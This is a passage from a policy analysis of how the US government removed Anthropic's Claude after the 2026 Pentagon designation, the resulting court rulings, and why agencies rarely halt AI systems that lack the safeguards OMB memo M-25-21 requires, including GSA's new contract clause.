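Hegseth then announced the designation. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, effective immediately, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Read literally, the order would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its formal notice on 4 March.

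The government was therefore calling Claude a security risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Anthropic pointed to this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) But the military was using Claude and needed time to replace it, which would explain the phase-out. Before the order, an official had said that cutting ties would require "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

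CBS News reported in March that an internal Pentagon memo gave the military 180 days to remove Anthropic's products but allowed exceptions for critical national security work that had no viable alternative. This resembles the AI waiver for critical agency operations. It is unclear whether the Pentagon granted any exceptions.

### How quickly agencies stopped using Claude

Some civilian departments acted within days. Reuters reported on 2 March, the first Monday after the order, that the departments of State, Treasury and Health and Human Services were ending their use of Anthropic's products. State switched its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model.

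Agencies responded differently to the president's directive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that agencies had followed it, but the court ruled in favor of some of the agencies Anthropic had sued, because those agencies had taken no relevant action or only interim measures. Some of them may have had little or no Claude software to remove.

Contractors also moved quickly. An investor at J2 Ventures said that ten of its companies with Pentagon work had stopped using Claude for defense and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. He said most interpreted the requirements very strictly because they had large defense contracts.

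#### Claude in the Iran war

The military could not move as fast. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The Next Web reported in June that Maven, the military's targeting system, was running Claude at the time. Newsweek reported that Maven, which the software company Palantir supplies, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The military was thus relying heavily on a product that Trump had just said "we don't need", but this did not breach the order, because the Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out.

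Claude was still in use more than two weeks later. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

#### The switch to other models

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. Michael also said that Maven and the rest of the Palantir work had moved "months ago". Together with Stanley's estimate, that suggests Maven switched between late April and July.

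The president's six-month deadline had passed on 27 August. If the remaining 10% had no exemption, the Pentagon missed it by at least two weeks. Some parts of the military set deadlines earlier than the Pentagon's own. The Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese report on a memo that Breaking Defense had obtained.

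Maven's users moved to newer versions of ChatGPT and to Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Michael said they liked ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He also said that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model because the leading model changes so often.

ChatGPT and Grok also joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal at the end of August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude does not appear to have been on that portal, so they did not strictly replace it. The Pentagon and Anthropic had been negotiating over adding Claude when they fell out.

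In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar and Michael are well placed to know, but both have reasons to describe the switch as painless. Palantir wants to keep the Pentagon as a customer, and Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and wrote the memo that justified the designation.

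One official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that work that takes four hours on government systems can take 20 minutes with Claude. The official mainly blamed the government's portal, which didn't allow users to build AI agents or connect the models to their email, so the comparison doesn't show that the replacement models are worse.

#### Where the government kept working with Anthropic

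The administration kept some ties with Anthropic. The California court noted in August that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model in a range of sensitive contexts. In early September a top Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

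Civilian agencies have been free to use Claude since late March, when a judge blocked the government-wide ban. It is unclear how many of the agencies that stopped using Claude have resumed.

### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling | What it meant for Claude |
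|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked the government-wide ban | Civilian agencies could use it |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington, DC | Refused to pause the Pentagon's other designation | The Pentagon could keep removing it |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Struck down the ban, the order to contractors and one designation | Civilian agencies could still use it |
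| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington, DC | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 | The Pentagon could keep removing it |

After the April ruling, contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, as MeriTalk explained.

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government's views on AI. The government first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, since the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after the orders.

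But Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the Pentagon may reject a supplier's terms but may not punish the supplier across the rest of the government and the economy for refusing to change them. The government was expected to appeal (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The government's main argument by then was about trust. Its concern was that if the military depended on Claude, Anthropic might later restrict another use the military needed. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

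The appeals court majority accepted a version of this. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In April, the same court had been reluctant to make the military prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during the war (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), though it recognized that Anthropic could suffer significant losses.

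Anthropic said it disagreed with the September ruling, and on 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported a rehearing, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors", according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026). The case was still open in November.

### How these orders differ from the safeguard rules

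| | Safeguard rules (M-25-21) | Kaspersky directive | Anthropic orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to go | High-impact AI that lacks a required practice | One company's products | One company's products |
| Who decides that | The agency that uses it | Homeland Security | The president and the defense secretary |
| Deadline | 365 days to comply, then no fixed date for removal | Start removing at 90 days | At once, or six months for agencies such as the Pentagon |
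| Follow-up | Annual inventory | Reports every 30 days until removal | No regular public reports |
| Substitute | Often none that avoids the missing work | Other antivirus software | ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini |

The biggest difference is that someone more senior had already decided whether Kaspersky and Claude were dangerous, so no agency had to. Under M-25-21, the agency that uses the system must decide, and it can decide that nothing needs to stop.

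Even when an order names a product, someone has to decide which uses count. An agency can easily find a Claude subscription, but it may not know that a contractor's software sends text to Claude in the background, or that a contractor wrote the software with Claude's help. When they were unsure what the Anthropic order covered, contractors that feared losing Pentagon work read it strictly and stopped using Claude, whereas an agency that is unsure what "principal basis" means can read the term narrowly and carry on.

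The orders were also easier to enforce because the government could cancel contracts. The Pentagon canceled its agreements with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. Once a contract ends, the supplier stops providing the service, so removal doesn't depend on every office choosing to comply. M-25-21 applies to particular uses of a model, so there may be no contract to cancel. An agency may have to stop using a model to rank benefit claims while it keeps paying for the same model to summarize reports.

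How disruptive the removals were probably depended mostly on whether substitutes were available. When the military took Claude out of Maven, Maven kept running on other models. Replacing a product rarely fixes a missing safeguard, though. If ICE replaced the face-matching software behind Mobile Fortify, it would still need to test the app, assess its impact and give people a way to challenge a match. It would also have to redo some of the testing, because the new software would make different mistakes. ICE's choice was to finish that work or do without the app, either of which is harder than changing suppliers.

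The 90% figure for removal comes from the official in charge of the change, which is a familiar weakness in this evidence. But Anthropic had a strong interest in contesting the orders, and its lawsuits made internal emails and the Pentagon's reasoning public. Nobody has comparable access to decisions to keep a high-impact system running, because M-25-21 gives the public no right to sue over them.

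The Kaspersky order concerned the company's ties to Russia, and the Anthropic order concerned a supplier that wanted more limits on its AI than the government did. Neither was about missing safeguards, so the removals don't show that an agency would give up a useful system because its impact assessment was unfinished. They do weaken the argument that agencies keep noncompliant systems because they can't remove them. If the Pentagon could change the model inside a targeting system within months, during a war, a civilian agency with 365 days' notice could probably have switched off a résumé screener or a fraud score, provided it was willing to have people do the work instead.

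## Who has the power and the incentive to switch a system off

The removal of Claude suggests that agencies can give up software they depend on when someone above them insists. M-25-21 does not require anyone above them to insist. The office that can most easily switch a system off usually has the most to lose by doing so, and the people with less to lose often don't know that the system lacks safeguards.

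| Actor | What it can do | What it has done | What a halt would cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program office | Stop using the system at once | Retired some systems, rarely giving a reason | Slower work, missed targets, perhaps a backlog |
| Chief AI Officer | Refuse a waiver or pilot, overturn a determination | Pushed some offices to finish safeguards | A fight with colleagues and less AI adoption to show |
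| OMB | Demand records, rewrite the rules | Granted 206 extensions, replaced the rules, collected inventories | A dispute with a department and a setback for its own AI policy |
| Congress | Pass a law, withhold money, hold hearings | Required inventories and guidance, but no halt | Little, unless a halt delays constituents' benefits |
| Courts | Block unlawful decisions, if someone sues | Apparently never enforced the halt clause | Nothing directly |

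### The program office

An AI system usually serves a program office, the part of an agency that pays benefits, screens travelers or hires staff. If that office leaves a noncompliant system on, the people it misjudges suffer most of the harm. M-25-21 sets no penalty for the office, and when inspectors general have found missing safeguards, they have recommended fixing the gaps rather than switching the systems off.

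Vought encouraged agencies to let the officials responsible for a program's results accept the risk of its AI. A decent argument for this is that agencies have experts OMB lacks, such as the health professionals who can judge medical AI, as Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a law review article. Friedler contributed to M-24-10, so she is partly assessing her own work. But officials who know a system well often want to keep it. For example, the official who best understands a fraud model is probably also the one whose recovery figures depend on it.

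The rules also give that official some room for interpretation. In M-24-10, Young told agencies to stop using AI for decisions if they couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Vought dropped that instruction and required "appropriate mitigations" instead. Friedler and Selbst argue that such a vague command lets staff claim to have done enough while avoiding real changes. The change is smaller than it looks, because Vought also told agencies to stop using high-impact AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". But the same official will often decide what is proper.

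### The Chief AI Officer

The Chief AI Officer is the obvious person to overrule a program office. If this officer overturns a determination or refuses to certify a pilot, the minimum practices apply, and a system that can't meet them has to stop. Vought did not specify who orders the shutdown if the program office resists. The duty to stop it belongs to "the agency", so the deputy secretary or the agency head might have to intervene.

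An agency's Chief AI Officer also has to promote AI. The White House fact sheet *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy", though it also makes them responsible for reducing risks from higher-impact AI. An officer can easily show how many tools the agency has launched, but nobody can count the people a halted system would have harmed.

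Some of these officers have a second job. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* reported that the chief information officers at Homeland Security and at Housing and Urban Development were also their departments' AI chiefs. A chief information officer runs much of a department's technology and could probably cut off a system in practice, but that officer's own staff might have built or bought it.

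Combining the two roles isn't necessarily a mistake, because offices are likely to share their plans early with someone who helps them get AI, and might hide them from an inspector. A Chief AI Officer can also make an office do work it has neglected, as when Hysen's team at Homeland Security got Hurricane Score tested for bias before the first deadline. Examples of a Chief AI Officer making an office switch a system off are harder to find.

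The Federation of American Scientists warned that agencies with little money or technical capacity, including some whose tools matter most to people on low incomes, may struggle to build safeguards. A Chief AI Officer at such an agency may not have the staff to find out which systems to stop.

### OMB and its accountability reviews

OMB has less of a stake in any one system than the agency using it. Its budget role also gives it leverage over agencies, but M-25-21 doesn't make their funding depend on complying with the halt clause.

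According to Friedler and Selbst, OMB has a single technical office, which could not feasibly oversee thousands of AI uses. OMB therefore requires steps that it can check easily, such as completing an impact assessment, and pays less attention to how well the AI works. So an accurate system has to stop if it lacks an independent review, even though a mediocre one with complete paperwork may keep running. Officials who see the missing review as a formality will be reluctant to give up a useful system over it.

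When OMB issued M-25-21, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told MeriTalk that "the true test" would be how OMB worked with agencies to carry it out. Vought mentioned "periodic accountability reviews" once in the memorandum, but set no schedule and did not require the results to be published. No results from any such review appear to have been published. OMB may have held reviews privately, and private pressure could explain some of the inventory updates in April 2026. But an agency has little reason to fear these reviews if it has never heard of one ending in a shutdown.

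Agencies have missed simpler deadlines under the same memorandum. Compliance plans and AI strategies were due by 30 September 2025, and FedScoop could find neither document for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown in their replies, which is a fair excuse for a short delay, but there is no penalty for a late plan either.

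Forcing a shutdown would also go against OMB's priorities. The main aim of M-25-21 is to speed up AI adoption, and in 2024 OMB had already treated interrupted services as a reason for extensions.

Canada involves its central office earlier. As Friedler and Selbst describe it, a department answers a questionnaire about a planned system and gets a risk score. An assistant deputy minister can approve systems at the two lowest risk levels, and the head of the department approves those at the third. At the highest level, the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, must approve the system. The department still supplies the answers, and promising more safeguards can lower the score, so it has a reason to make a system look less risky. But the riskiest systems need outside approval before launch, when it is easier to refuse.

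### Congress and the courts

Congress could write the halt clause into law, with a fixed deadline and a consequence for missing it. So far it has required only guidance and inventories, and even the inventory requirement should lapse in about a year unless Congress renews it or OMB continues it.

Courts can enforce a specific legal duty, even against OMB. In an opinion published by FindLaw, a federal court held that OMB had violated acts of 2022 and 2023 by taking down a public database of apportionments, the decisions that control how agencies may spend their money. No court appears to have made a comparable ruling on either of OMB's AI memoranda. Because M-25-21 gives the public no rights, someone harmed by a noncompliant system has to sue under another law.

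The American Council of Learned Societies successfully sued over the cancellation of more than $100 million in humanities grants, which staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had selected with help from ChatGPT. According to JBizNews' *Judge Issues Scathing 143 Page Ruling Against DOGE for Using ChatGPT*, Judge Colleen McMahon found the cancellations unconstitutional and concluded that the officials had no authority to direct them. Ascher's *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* recommends the decision to agencies as a handbook of what not to do with language models.

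The ruling was reportedly based on the Constitution and the officials' lack of authority, so an agency with clear authority over its grants could use a badly tested model without losing on those grounds. A ruling like this can also undo the decisions without requiring the agency to switch off the tool.

People also need to know that AI was involved before they can object to it, and agencies no longer have to tell them. Someone who gets a denial letter that doesn't mention AI will probably appeal the denial without challenging the system behind it.

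### Why a running system is hard to stop

An agency that halts a system before launch loses only the benefits it hoped for, but once the system is in use, the agency may no longer be able to do the work without it.

Suppose an office has 40 people checking claims by hand. It brings in a model that does most of the checking, and three years later 10 of them remain. Switching the model off in its first month would have been a nuisance, but switching it off now would leave 10 people with the work of 40. At the government's usual hiring speed, the backlog would grow for almost three months before the first replacements arrived, and somebody would have to teach them a process the office abandoned years ago.

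Government staff cuts have made this problem worse. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). OMB requires suitable human oversight for high-impact uses, but Rojas was not talking about those in particular. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop.

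Still, the staff shortage Rojas described affects the halt clause. A department that can't spare people to check a system's output probably can't spare people to do the work without the system. It will also struggle to finish the safeguards, because training operators, reviewing results and hearing appeals all take staff time. Staff cuts therefore make it harder both to comply and to stop using the system, which makes it more tempting to do neither.

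Even modest tools can become hard to give up. A State Department official who works on AI training estimated that the department's chatbot saves its users an average of about two hours a week, Will reported. For every 1,000 users, that comes to 2,000 hours a week, or the work of 50 full-time employees. The estimate may be high, given the official's job, but it helps explain why State kept the chatbot and changed only the model when it had to drop Anthropic.

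AI is also often one feature of a larger product, and it is easy to switch off separately if the product has a setting for it. If a supplier has built a ranking model into case management software without an off switch, the agency has to replace the software, persuade the supplier to change it, or tell staff to ignore the rankings. Telling staff to ignore them is by far the cheapest, but the agency can't easily check that they do.

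The supplier may also be able to change the model without the agency's involvement, so a test from March may not apply to the system staff use in June. Vought said only that agencies "should consider" contract terms that prevent dependence on one vendor. FedScoop reported that five leading AI companies agreed in 2025 to offer their models to agencies for $1 or less for a year. This lets agencies try AI cheaply, but staff may come to rely on a product before the agency has seen its normal price or finished checking it.

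### The new contract clause

In the fall of 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, partly addressed the supplier problem by issuing a standard contract clause for large language models (LLMs). The clause lets the government "suspend use of the LLM at any time" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). This is broader than the June draft, which tied suspension to performance problems. Suppliers also have seven days to report any material change that makes a model's output more biased, weakens its guardrails or degrades its performance.

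The General Services Administration's AI contract clause overrides conflicting terms of service and requires suppliers to report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. An agency with this clause in its contract would have a hard time arguing that the supplier wouldn't let it stop using the system.

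Leaving a supplier could still be expensive. If the government terminates an order because of the supplier's failures, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order. On a $4 million order with $1.5 million in decommissioning costs, the supplier would owe at most $1 million and the agency would have to cover the other $500,000. Termination may also be slow. The June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem first, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Suspension is probably the quicker way to comply with the halt clause.

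The contract clause makes it easier for an agency to switch off a system, but doesn't give it any new reason to do so. The clause covers only language models, so it wouldn't apply to a lot of high-impact AI, such as the face matching in Mobile Fortify or a fraud score from a conventional statistical model. It took effect on 19 October 2026, and contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts, which cover the systems that agencies already depend on.

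An agency could also suspend a model for reasons unrelated to safeguards. The clause lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reported that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use that phrase against content they dislike. The Anthropic order suggests that political leaders are more willing to remove a model over a dispute like that than over an unfinished impact assessment.

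### Whether a deadline can work without shutdowns

A lack of shutdowns doesn't prove that the halt clause failed. The best possible result is that the deadline gets every agency to finish its safeguards, so no system has to stop.

A weak threat can be enough to get an office to comply when the required work takes little time. Suppose an office needs 200 staff hours to finish the safeguards for a system, and losing the system would add 5,000 hours of work. The office can expect to save time by complying if it thinks the chance that someone will enforce the halt clause is above 4%. If the safeguards would take 3,000 hours, the chance has to be above 60%.

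If a deadline is rarely enforced, agencies should therefore adopt cheap safeguards more reliably than expensive ones. OMB's data fit this loosely. Agencies reported that they had set up a way to give feedback about three times as often as an appeals process. Feedback can be collected with a web form, while appeals need staff for as long as the system runs. But agencies often marked appeals as not applicable, which could explain much of the gap.

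Stopping a useful tool can also do harm. VA's 90 deployed high-impact uses include AI that helps staff review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams, according to FedScoop. Suppose a tool like this finds one extra growth in every 50 exams, and its impact assessment is a month late. A hospital that does 300 exams a month would miss six growths if it switched the tool off for that month. Most people would want the hospital to leave the tool on and finish the assessment quickly.

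But if a halt would seriously disrupt patient care, the agency probably has grounds for a waiver, and by leaving the tool on without one it avoids having to make its case in public. The agency would also find it much harder to argue that a halt would do harm when the missing safeguard is testing, because it doesn't know how many growths the tool finds or how often it is wrong.

It would take evidence that the inventories don't contain to tell a deadline that worked from one that nobody enforced.

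| Evidence | If the deadline worked | If nobody enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of tests and assessments | Mostly before 3 April 2026 | Often later, or missing |
| Changes after testing | Offices fixed or narrowed some systems | The paperwork changed and the systems didn't |
| Downgrades near the deadline | Staff use the output differently, or the old label was wrong | Staff use the output as before, and the old label was right |
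| Planned systems that couldn't meet the practices | Offices delayed or canceled some | Offices launched them anyway |
| Use of systems that missed the deadline | It stopped, or a waiver covered it | It continued without a waiver |

Usage logs for systems that missed the deadline would be the most informative, because logs from an agency that finished on time would look much the same whether or not the order was enforced. The clearest known example of a missed deadline is EPA's unfinished high-impact system. The agency told FedScoop that it would "take any necessary corrective actions" as part of its "standard process", which suggests that it saw the missing safeguards as work to finish rather than a reason to stop using the system. Logs from a few dozen similar systems for April and May 2026 would probably show what agencies usually do, which can't be determined from one system.
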